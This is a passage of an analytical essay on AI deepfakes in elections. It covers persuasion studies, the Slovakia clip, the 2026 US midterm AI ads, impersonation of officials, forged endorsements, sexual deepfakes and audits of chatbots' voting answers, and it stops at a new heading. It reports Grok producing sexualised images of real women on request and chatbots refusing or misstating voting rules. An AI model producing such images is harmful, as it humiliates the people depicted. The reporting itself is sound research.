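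KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a 2026 Utah Valley University study in which 632 people said how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, watched one of four videos about it, and then answered again. Each side of the question had one real video and one synthetic one. Almost 60% of those who saw a synthetic video said it was real, compared with only 50% of those who saw a real one. The participants who were most confident in their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong.

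This 60% is the share of people who thought footage of somebody arguing about an initiative was genuine, while the 42% from 2020 is the share who accepted a scandal about a famous senator, so the two figures don't show that belief has risen by half. The Utah study also had no written or audio version, so it didn't repeat Barari, Lucas and Munger's comparison of video with text and audio. Because fakes have improved, the older finding that many viewers could spot a deepfake if they looked carefully no longer holds. It is still unsettled whether the older study's main result, that video deceives no better than text, holds for these better fakes.

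### From belief to opinion and votes

The Utah study found no statistically significant difference in how far the real and synthetic videos changed people's opinions. This suggests that a campaign could replace a filmed spokesperson with a synthetic one and lose little persuasive effect. But if the groups were about equal in size, some 316 people saw each kind of video, and a gap of seven percentage points between two simple percentages could easily go undetected. Kaye Banner, a student researcher on the project, took the result as a sign of how successful deepfake disinformation could be. That goes a bit far, because someone who hears a good argument for a ballot initiative can reasonably change their mind whether or not the speaker is real.

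The Warren experiment is closer to an attack on a candidate. The deepfake made people feel more negative about her, but only slightly more than the audio and text versions did, and not significantly more than the ordinary attack ad did. People aged 65 and over reacted more strongly to the fakes than younger people did, although both groups were equally good at detecting them.

If a deepfake has about the same effect as an attack ad, then research on ads gives a rough idea of the last step. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, pooled 59 experiments in which some 34,000 people watched ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect was small and measured soon after viewing, but it could matter in a very close race. Its small size also suggests that the last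 two steps, where better software helps least, are the hardest for most fakes.

### The fake audio in Slovakia

Slovakia's election of September 30, 2023 is the one people most often say a deepfake decided. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that AI had been used. The clip appeared during the 48-hour campaign silence before the vote, which made it awkward to rebut.

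Smer, whose leader Robert Fico had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, then beat Progressive Slovakia by about 23% to 18%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and some commentators concluded that the election was the first swung by a deepfake.

The exit polls don't support that conclusion. Pollsters interviewed people after they had voted, when the clip was already circulating, so their answers should have reflected any votes it changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result must have some other cause, such as Smer voters being less willing to talk to pollsters.

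Smer's lead of nearly 148,000 votes is another difficulty. To account for it, the clip would have had to persuade about 74,000 people, one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's would-be voters, to switch to Smer. If it had led them to stay at home instead, it would have had to influence nearly 148,000, more than one in five. Either would be a remarkable effect for one recording in two days. Even after finishing first, Fico still needed coalition partners to become prime minister.

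Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, argue that the usual story neglects the electorate. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and were receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, which politicians helped to amplify. The people most ready to believe that Šimečka was stealing the election may have been people who would never have voted for him. De Nadal and Jančárik also point to encrypted messaging apps, where outsiders can't count views, so there is no good estimate of how many people even saw the clip. The clip may have changed some votes. To change the winner, it would have needed large effects at all four steps, and there is no direct evidence for any of them.

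### What the 2026 results can and can't show

The American midterms seem to suggest the opposite. Republican groups had faked James Talarico's face and voice for months, but he beat Ken Paxton and became the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in Texas since 1988 (McFall, 2026, *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*). Abdul El-Sayed, the target of the board-game ad, won in Michigan. Democrats took both houses of Congress, although Republicans had paid for most of the AI ads. Javaid's headline after the election was that the ads "didn't sway voters".

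The election results can't show how the AI ads affected Talarico's vote, because we don't know what vote he would have got without them. Suppose he won by four points. If he would have won by six without the ads, they reduced his margin by two points but didn't change the outcome. If he would have won by only two, the ads helped him. These margins are invented, but a win of any size is compatible with the ads having hurt him or helped him.

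Democrats had many other reasons to do well. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and McFall notes that forecasters had projected a Democratic victory, though not one on this scale. Michael Traugott, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, blamed the candidates Trump had promoted in Senate and governors' races. The choice of targets also distorts the comparison. Sponsors spend heavily against opponents who look capable of winning, so the most deepfaked candidates tend to be strong, and a fair number will win regardless of the ads.

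The same caution applies to candidates who used AI to promote themselves. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) mentions Spencer Pratt, who appeared as Batman while running for mayor of Los Angeles, and Steve Hilton, who appeared as a gladiator while running for governor of California. Neither won. But Hilton was a Republican running statewide in California in a Democratic year, so there is little reason to blame his use of AI for the loss. Conventional advertising didn't prevent Republican losses either, even though the party outspent Democrats by more than $400 million overall, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026).

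The Express Tribune (2026) reported that, before the vote, strategists and other experts had said the AI ads appeared to be effective. It is not always clear what such ads are effective at. Rahmanan, in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that getting people to watch and share an absurd ad may have become as important to campaigns as changing minds. A sponsor with that aim accepts that fewer viewers will believe the ad so that more will see it, and could consider it a success even if it wins no votes.

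Democrats hoped the ads attacking Talarico would backfire, and he used the fakes as an argument against the people who made them. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks on him. He denies that he is a member of the Chinese Communist Party or supports sex-change surgery for children, so by October he was answering some of the claims individually. Another of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI."

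Such a backlash is plausible. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns said they were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly. Elizabeth Bennion, a political scientist at Indiana University South Bend, told McFall that a campaign risks a backlash when voters think its attacks have become unfair or exploitative. But a backlash, like the original fake, affects votes only through a series of steps. A voter has to see the ad, recognise that it is fabricated, hold it against the sponsor and then vote on that basis. Most Texans who disliked Paxton's methods may have been planning to vote against him anyway.

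A sponsor could measure an ad's overall effect on votes by withholding it from a randomly chosen set of media markets and comparing the change in votes there with the change elsewhere. To isolate the contribution of AI, the sponsor would also need to run a conventional ad with the same message in a third set of markets. If the 2020 experiment is a good guide, the two ads would perform about equally, and AI mainly let Republicans in 2026 make a familiar kind of ad for less money.

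### Dismissing real recordings as fake

Fakes can also affect elections by making genuine recordings easier to deny. Once people know that software can fabricate anything, a politician embarrassed by a real recording can claim that it is a deepfake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of this tactic the liar's dividend. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's law and AI initiative, told Walker that he considers it a greater danger than people being fooled by synthetic media.

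Trump has given two examples. In August 2024 he said that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally at an airport near Detroit, although thousands of people had attended and news cameras had filmed them. In September 2025 he said that a video of somebody throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, after his own staff had treated it as real. He added that AI would be handy to blame if something really bad happened.

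*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments that tested whether the tactic works on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, some from a written report and some from video. They then read a response that the researchers had invented for the politician, and said how much they supported him or her. Some responses encouraged uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others tried to rally supporters by blaming the story on the politician's opponents.

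When participants read about the scandal in a written report, both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party. They worked better than apologising or keeping quiet. When participants could watch the scandal on video, the denials had little or no effect. The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, so the damage seems to have been confined to the story in question.

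A denial gives readers a reason to distrust a reporter's account of what a politician said, but it works less well against video because viewers have apparently heard the politician say it. Video's protection against denials depends on people treating it as good evidence, and Schiff, Schiff and Bueno collected their data before anyone could make a realistic video from a typed request. In the Utah study, half the people who watched a genuine video either thought it was fake or weren't sure. They had been asked whether it was real, which probably made them more suspicious than usual, and no politician was urging them to doubt it.

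Barari, Lucas and Munger had already found a partisan form of this suspicion in 2020, when participants more often dismissed real clips that embarrassed their own side. Sarah Kreps of Cornell suggested to Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and people may come to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. If that habit spreads, denying genuine video could start to work as well as denying written reports did in the experiments, which would most benefit politicians with something real to hide.

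## Impersonation, false endorsements and sexual deepfakes

An impostor who contacts officials privately needs to fool only one of them, while a public fake usually has to influence thousands of people to affect an election. In spring 2025, senators, governors and business leaders began getting texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SecurityWeek. The calls didn't come from her number, but some people heard a voice that sounded like hers. The contact list was probably more useful to the impostor than the voice, because senators' private numbers are harder to get than recordings of a public figure.

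### Private calls and messages

The person who posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio that June used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that looked like a State Department email address. Signal users choose their own display names, so the name did not verify the sender's identity. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, the impostor left voicemails for at least two people and invited another by text to talk on Signal, probably to gain access to information or accounts. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The department still sent the warning to every US embassy and consulate, as Fortune (2025) reported.

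The FBI first warned the public about such messages in May 2025, when it dated them to that April. By December it had traced them back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes how the impostor usually texts the target, briefly discusses a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. There the impostor may ask about trade or security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention that a company is considering the target for its board.

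Some impostors then ask for a passport copy or a wire transfer to a foreign bank. Others ask for an authentication code, which lets them copy the target's contact list, or for an introduction to somebody the target knows. Contact lists and introductions give impostors new people to approach, which may explain why the targets have included officials' relatives and friends.

These contacts differ from a public deepfake in ways that mostly favour the attacker. Reporters and Jon Ossoff's staff can examine a fake video of him that appears online, but only the recipient hears a voicemail, so nobody will correct it unless that person becomes suspicious. The recipient also has a reason to answer quickly, since few officials want to ignore a secretary of state. The attacker also needs very few successes. If one person in 50 believes a fake and acts on it, a public video may change very little, but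 an impostor who messages 50 officials can expect to get into one account.

A claim made privately is easy to check. The FBI recommends looking up the person's number independently and calling it, and agreeing on a secret word with family members. It also suggests listening closely to tone and word choice, but this seems much less useful because it says in the same notice that cloned and real voices can sound nearly identical.

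An impostor's questions can be more revealing than the voice. The person impersonating Wiles asked questions whose answers Wiles would have known, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked politically loaded questions about the coming US election, and ended the call.

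Some impostors want money or favors rather than state secrets. In October 2026, Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard over an alleged extortion scheme. According to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026), members of the group allegedly first called politicians, officials and businesspeople while posing as the private secretaries of senior figures, to win their trust and collect personal details. The supposed senior figures then contacted the targets to ask for money for political operations, jobs for certain people or contracts. Investigators say the group used AI to imitate officials' voices, and could invent conversations between two officials and forward them to a target as proof.

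*Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), an English-language AFP story carried in the Jamaica Observer, describes judges and governors as the people extorted, but the Mexican accounts say that the group imitated these officials. In a scheme like this, the targets can lose money, while the imitated officials find that somebody has been demanding bribes in their names.

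AI was probably not essential to the scheme. According to Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026), the authorities say it had operated since at least 2021, when convincing voice clones were much harder to make. They also say the former treasurer's inside knowledge of government helped him run it. On October 6 a judge ordered all five to stand trial for extortion and kept them in custody, but the allegations are still unproven.

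Lower-ranking officials are also targets now that cloning a voice takes so little audio. Cole (2026) reports in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* that scammers copied one sheriff's voice.

### Jonathan Rinaldi and the forged endorsements

A false endorsement uses somebody else's reputation to win votes. The forger needs a logo or a face that voters trust, and the supposed endorser may not find out until the post has spread. The forgery deceives voters and also harms the supposed endorser, particularly if it is an institution that has to stay out of politics.

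Jonathan Rinaldi was the Republican candidate for New York City Council in District 29, in Queens, in 2025. That October, PoliticsNY's *Queens City Council candidate Jonathan Rinaldi accused of posting fabricated endorsements* (2025) reported that his accounts had carried fake newspaper articles about endorsements, and that he denied fabricating any. Press exposure evidently did little to deter him, since he kept posting AI-generated videos and doctored photographs in the following weeks (Schwach, *Queens council hopeful continues voter misinformation campaign*, 2025).

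This case is unusually well documented because prosecutors obtained Rinaldi's search history and the prompts he allegedly typed. The Queens District Attorney's *Former City Council Candidate Charged with Forgery for Disseminating Altered Political Endorsements* reconstructs one post from October 4. Rinaldi allegedly searched Google for "bob holden endorses", meaning Robert Holden, then a Democratic council member, and then told an AI program to put his own face on a man in another picture. He allegedly added that it could leave the head unchanged because "they are both bald". About two hours after the search, a fake New York Post article appeared on Facebook with a picture of Holden shaking Rinaldi's hand.

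The other posts described in the complaint include:

- an endorsement sheet from the Queens Jewish Alliance, altered to replace the incumbent, Lynn Schulman, with Rinaldi
- AI-generated videos in which supposed police officers from the local precinct and children from a public school back him, though none of the people shown worked or studied there
- a fake Amsterdam News story saying that police had questioned Schulman about hacking, made with Google's Gemini from a photograph of her meeting sanitation officers
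- a video made with OpenAI's Sora, posted eleven days before the election, in which a news anchor announces that Schulman has dropped out

The last of these could have done the most direct damage, because a Schulman supporter who believed it would have had little reason to vote in that race. The endorsement sheet probably depended on AI the least, since anyone with ordinary editing software could have changed one name on it.

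In a recorded call, the head of the Queens Jewish Alliance asked Rinaldi to remove the sheet. According to prosecutors, he replied that he was "just using asymmetrical warfare" against the establishment. The post came down but was back on his accounts by October 29. He lost the election.

Rinaldi then ran as a Democrat for the State Assembly. In April 2026 he posted an AI video of his opponent, Andrew Hevesi, and added the comment "Ai" only after a reporter asked about the missing disclosure (Queens Daily Eagle, *Assembly candidate posts AI deepfake of Hevesi days after fraud accusation*). He lost the primary by about 76 percentage points, and detectives arrested him the next morning, June 24 (Schwach and Kaye, *Queens candidate arrested over deceptive use of AI on campaign trail*). He is charged with three counts of third-degree forgery and 15 of possessing a forged instrument. He is presumed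 innocent, and faces up to two years in prison if convicted. A judge ordered him to return to court on August 19. Rinaldi told the Associated Press that the case was about free speech, and would neither confirm nor deny making the posts.

The forgery law is older than generative AI. Taylorville Daily News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* explains that it covers anyone who falsely makes or alters a "written instrument" to defraud, deceive or injure, and that the definition includes online writing. A fake newspaper page easily fits that definition, but a video of a synthetic police officer speaking to a camera may not, so the law could work better against forged documents than against deepfake videos.

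The AI Incident Database lists more than two dozen harmed parties for this incident, including Schulman, Holden, CNN, the school, the police precinct, Facebook users and "epistemic integrity". The list shows how many names a single forger can misuse, but it isn't evidence that anyone believed him.

### Celebrities and campaign donors

Fake celebrity endorsements drew more attention in 2024. In April, during India's general election, videos spread that appeared to show the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and supporting the opposition Congress party. Both actors said the videos were fake. Russian operations have also cloned celebrity voices, including Tom Cruise's.

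In August 2024, Donald Trump posted images, some of them AI-generated, that suggested Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and wrote that he accepted. Three weeks later, Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and said the false endorsement had made her want to be very open about her actual plans for the election. Her post linked to a government site about registering to vote, and about 406,000 people visited the site through that link in a day. Swift might well have endorsed Harris anyway, but a celebrity with a huge audience can counter a false endorsement far more effectively than the Queens Jewish Alliance can.

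Other forgers impersonate politicians to get money from their supporters. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes an FBI warning issued three weeks before the midterms. Scammers collect donations in a candidate's name, sell campaign merchandise that never arrives, or promise guaranteed returns from an investment pool that supposedly pays out if the candidate wins. They encourage victims to recruit others. In another scheme, scammers message people to say they aren't registered to vote and include a link to a fake state website that collects their personal details.

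The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024) already describes investment-pool and missing-merchandise scams, so scammers have not needed AI to devise new schemes. AI makes the existing ones more convincing by cloning voices and writing messages without the clumsy mistakes that used to give scammers away. Supporters are natural targets because they already want to give. They lose money, and the candidate loses donations and perhaps some goodwill.

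Scammers also use deepfakes of politicians in paid ads. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in October 2025 that it had found 63 scam advertisers using political themes on Facebook and Instagram, some with deepfakes of Trump and other politicians offering non-existent government benefits. Together, the advertisers had spent $49 million on ads, only part of it on ads with deepfakes.

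Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes a scheme in which deepfake clips of a senior FBI official directed fraud victims seeking help to a counterfeit version of the bureau's complaint site.

### Cara Hunter and the sexual deepfakes

An attacker can make a sexual deepfake with little more than a photograph of the target's face. It can humiliate her even if viewers don't believe it is real, so an AI disclaimer would not undo the harm.

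In April 2022, a pornographic video said to show Cara Hunter began spreading on WhatsApp. Hunter, then 26, was a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly seeking re-election for the Social Democratic and Labour Party. She says that about three weeks before the election, a stranger messaged her during her grandmother's ninetieth birthday party to ask whether she was the woman in the video. Because it was spreading through WhatsApp, she could not see who had it or reply to everyone who did. Strangers sent her sexual messages, and a man accosted her in the street.

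Hunter has said she feared a public statement would bring the video more viewers. Candidates who face fake attack ads have the same worry, but she would also have had to discuss pornography with voters in the last weeks of a campaign. She describes the video as a deepfake, and police told her they couldn't find out who had made it. She kept her seat by 14 votes, so the video could have unseated her by putting off a handful of voters, though nobody knows how many votes she lost because of it, if any.

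For *Deepfake Pornography Goes to Washington* (2024), the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for the names and nicknames of every member of the US Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual imagery depicting 26 members, 25 of them women. About one in six congresswomen appeared on the sites, and the study put women's risk at 70 times that of men. Younger members were more likely to appear, but party made no difference.

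The gap between women and men is far too large to be chance, but the exact multiple depends on the one man the researchers found. Finding a second would have halved it. The study also counted mentions on public sites, not images or viewers, and would have missed a video shared privately, like the one of Hunter.

Making such pictures became even easier at the end of 2025, when users of X began asking Grok, a general-purpose chatbot built into the platform, to undress women in photographs or put them in revealing clothes. Grok often posted the results publicly. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, was among the targets. The British Labour MP Jess Asato said users made such images of her after she spoke out about the practice, which suggests that some wanted to punish her for it.

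The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about three million of the 4.6 million Grok produced over 11 days were sexualised. It identified Busch and Kamala Harris among the people shown. The estimate covers everyone depicted, so it doesn't measure how often politicians were targeted. X restricted the feature in January 2026 after governments objected. In the United States, a 2025 law already made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

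### Whether the attacks drive women out of politics

There is good reason to expect sexual deepfakes to deter women from running for office. A woman considering a run for a local council can see what happened to Hunter and may decide that the seat isn't worth the risk. But there is little direct evidence of this effect, and some of the best-known targets did not leave politics. Hunter stayed in the Assembly and campaigned for a change in the law. Azma Bokhari, a provincial minister in Pakistan, said that a sexual deepfake had left her shattered, but she remained in office and went to court.

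The clearest case of a candidate withdrawing after an alleged sexual deepfake involved a man, Muharrem İnce, who left Turkey's presidential race three days before the May 2023 vote. He complained of a smear campaign that included a supposed sex tape, which he called a deepfake. He was also polling badly and under pressure to stop splitting the opposition, so the tape may not have been decisive.

Surveys of women in office cover abuse in general. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, interviewed 55 women legislators from 39 countries for *Sexism, Harassment and Violence against Women Parliamentarians* (2016). Most of those who had suffered abuse said it had strengthened their determination to continue. But the interviews included only women who were still in parliament, so they missed anyone whom abuse had driven out or deterred from running. The study also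 predates modern deepfakes.

Following the 25 congresswomen from the American Sunlight Project's study wouldn't settle the question either. If one congresswoman in ten normally leaves at each election, two or three of the 25 would be expected to leave, and there would be about a one in ten chance of five or more leaving by chance alone. Even a doubling of the departure rate would be hard to detect. A better study would follow several thousand local politicians and potential candidates, record who becomes a target, and compare how many targets and non-targets later run for office. It would also need to adjust for prominence, since well-known women are more likely to be targets and may have stronger reasons to stay.

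## False information about when, how and whether to vote

False information about voting procedures can cost a candidate votes without changing anyone's mind, because supporters may turn up a day late or leave a required signature off a postal ballot. Sometimes the information comes from a person who deliberately deceives voters to reduce turnout, and sometimes from a chatbot's unintended error, such as a deadline copied from the last election. The voter's ballot doesn't count in either case, but intent matters in court and affects the remedy, since a company can correct a faulty chatbot while an impostor will look for another way to reach voters.

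False information about voting can work even on a candidate's most loyal supporters because, unlike most fake attacks on candidates, it can change a vote without first changing the voter's opinion.

### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a robocall (an automated call that plays a recording) in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered it. He had recently worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

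Kramer hired Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, to make the recording and gave him a script. Carpenter told NBC News that he had cloned Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs in under 20 minutes for about a dollar, and that Kramer had paid him $150.

The next step was to fake the caller ID. A caller can often choose the number that appears on the recipient's screen, which lets a business show its main line instead of an employee's extension. Kramer's calls showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a pro-Biden campaign. A suspicious recipient who checked the number would have found another reason to believe the call. American phone companies are supposed to rate how sure they are that a caller has a right to the number shown. Lingo Telecom, which put these calls onto the network, gave them the highest rating.

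The fake Biden used one of the president's favourite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for the November election: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. But the New Hampshire primary was already confusing, because Biden's name wasn't on the ballot. The national party had wanted South Carolina to vote first, New Hampshire had gone ahead anyway, and Biden's supporters had to write in his name.

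The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. He announced an investigation the next day, so many voters could have heard that the call was fake before the polls opened. Biden won about 64% of the vote, nearly 55,000 votes more than Phillips. A month later, an Associated Press story carried by PBS cited the calls as evidence that attempts to interfere in elections with AI-generated content had already begun.

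Biden won, but the calls may still have kept some people from voting. If one in 50 of the 25,000 calls had kept a voter at home, 500 votes would have been lost, or about 0.4% of the roughly 124,000 cast. Nobody could detect a change that small in overall turnout, which also depends on the weather and how close people expect the race to be. But states record who voted, so a researcher with Kramer's call list could compare turnout among the people he called with turnout among similar voters he didn't call. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

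### The Connolly video and the Khan audio

A forger can also keep people at home by telling them that their candidate is no longer running. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake video on Facebook showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, using synthetic versions of real journalists, and included the claim that the election would not go ahead. A withdrawal was easy to believe because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had quit the race earlier that month.

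OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* collects press coverage of the case. Users shared the video nearly 30,000 times before Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it. The Irish Independent reported 160,000 views. That would mean almost one share for every five views, which is implausibly high, so the two figures probably cover different copies of the video or different times. Connolly called the video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" and complained to the Electoral Commission.

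On October 24 she won with about 63% of first-preference votes. She had been ahead in the polls, and her lead was far too large for the video to threaten. The video may still have kept some of her supporters at home, though others could have checked the news after watching it and voted as planned.

Pakistan had a similar case in February 2024. On the eve of the general election, an audio clip circulated in which the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan seemed to tell his supporters to boycott the vote. His party said it was fake. The party had been using a clone of Khan's voice to deliver speeches he had approved from prison, so supporters could no longer take an artificial-sounding voice as a sign that a message wasn't his. Candidates backed by the party still won more seats than any other group, but it is unknown how many voters heard the clip or obeyed it.

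In all three cases the fake spread within a few days of the vote, which left little time to correct it. If 1,000 people believed a false withdrawal and half of those still deceived learned the truth each day, 500 would still believe it after one day, but only about one would after ten. In Pakistan, the authorities also suspended mobile phone service on polling day, which made it harder for voters to check a rumour. But a fake released on the last evening may reach few people before they vote, and it can't affect anyone who has already voted early or by post. A false registration deadline has to spread weeks earlier to do any damage.

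### AI videos of officers at polling places

Fear can keep people from voting even when they are unsure whether a message is true. A voter who thinks there is a one in ten chance of meeting immigration agents at a polling place may stay home, especially if a relative could face deportation.

In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video of masked police officers walking around a polling station and looking at how people were voting. The site classified the video as AI-generated and found no credible evidence that the event had happened. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report by PolitiFact's Ellen Hine on an AI-made video of immigration agents at a voting site, which may be the same clip. Users who shared the video Hine described claimed it showed what Donald Trump wanted for the midterms.

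That claim suggests that at least some of them were attacking Trump, and may have thought they were warning voters. The video could still have frightened people. In a September poll by the University of California San Diego, 40% of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that immigration officers would appear at polling places in their area, and the share was higher among minorities. Much of this fear surely had other causes. Immigration arrests had surged over the summer, and officials said they had no plans to send agents to the polls in large numbers but would not rule out sending them in specific circumstances. Federal law largely prohibits armed officers and civil law enforcement at polling places, and knowing this might have reassured some voters more than learning that one video was fake.

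More alarming versions of this tactic come from forecasts. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* described two hypothetical examples: a synthetic clip of armed people arguing outside a polling place in a minority neighbourhood, and a Spanish-language voice message in the name of a county elections office, warning that voters without "verified identification" might face questioning. Both are plausible, but they were predictions rather than real cases.

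### How often chatbots get the rules wrong

A chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline without anyone intending harm. The model learns from text that includes pages about past elections. Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, but the search may return an out-of-date page, and sometimes they don't search at all. American election rules are especially hard to get right because they differ between states, and often between counties, and change from one election to the next.

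Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, presented an audit of these answers days before the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that he tested chatbots and Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. He asked who is eligible to vote and when, where and how to do so. The answers were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, but consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The language of the question also affected whether Google offered an overview.

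Some models refused to answer. A refusal is better than a wrong deadline, particularly if it comes with a link to the state's election website, but it doesn't answer the voter's question. Refusals also make the accuracy figure harder to interpret. A chatbot that refused a fifth of the questions and answered 95% of the rest correctly would give a correct answer to only 76% of all the questions.

A second 2026 audit seems much less favourable. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. They asked 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and checked the answers against official sources. Only 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete.

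Most of the gap between the two audits probably comes from how strictly the answers were marked. In 16% of the English answers, the core information was right but the model left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Another 12% were outdated or wrong, so about 88% had no such error, which is not far below Greene's range. The institute also chose its states partly because their rules had recently changed, so it expected more errors than in a national sample.

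Some mistakes could do more damage than others. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave November 4 as Election Day instead of November 3. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix ballot signatures that officials can't verify, five business days after the election instead of the five calendar days allowed in 2026. A voter who relied on the old rule could have waited until Tuesday, November 10, two days after the real deadline. Answers from some models included a warning that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself void a Pennsylvania postal ballot, although a 2025 court ruling had ended that rule. This mistake would not have harmed a voter who believed it and dated the envelope carefully.

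GPT-5.5 did best, answering 89% of the English questions completely and accurately, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. The researchers asked each question only once and had to collect Muse Spark's answers by hand, so small differences between models mean little. They reached the other five models through developer interfaces (APIs), which may lack safeguards that the companies build into their consumer apps.

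Missing sources are a warning sign that users can see. When a model cited none, probably because it hadn't searched the web, only about a third of its answers were complete. Fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without sources were complete.

In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and the share that was outdated or wrong rose to 18%. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in a particular state, the models gave complete answers only 42% of the time, 35 points below the English figure. Most of the overall decline came from missing details. Literal translation caused other problems, such as confusion between polling places and county election offices. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that other languages have similar problems, but Greene's better results in Chinese suggest that not all do.

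The models were much better at rejecting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about topics such as voter-roll tampering, the models refuted the claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. They did best on famous fraud stories that journalists had already debunked. A new rumour about one county might be harder to refute, because the model would have less reporting to find.

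AI answers can be accurate but still omit information voters need. *AI and Elections*, a study by States United, a group that works on election rules, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the study found no errors in 402 responses. But the later round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of the responses were only lists of links, with no statements that could be wrong. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of its responses. When asked who was running for governor, it left out at least one candidate 89% of the time.

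Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a worse result from a Forum AI study, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. The study tested chatbots on the news, so this figure shouldn't be read as their error rate on questions about how to vote.

The results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest. In January 2024, election officials and AI experts rated answers from five leading models for AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) and judged about half of them inaccurate. Proof News, under the same title, reported that Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral each had more than 60% of their answers marked inaccurate. Answers from four of the five models wrongly stated that Nevadans couldn't register on Election Day. Proof News' *AI Models Falter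 Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes a follow-up in which 48% of 250 answers in English and Spanish contained incorrect information.

The same year, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, tested AI answers to questions from voters with disabilities. More than a third of the answers included false information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting. Some answers were about curbside voting, which lets people vote from their cars. A voter who can't get into the building may have no other way to vote in person.

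These studies used different questions and standards, so the fall from about 50% to under 10% measures progress only roughly. But it is too large for those differences alone to explain. Newer models are better, and web search lets them look up current rules.

### How many voters could get a wrong answer

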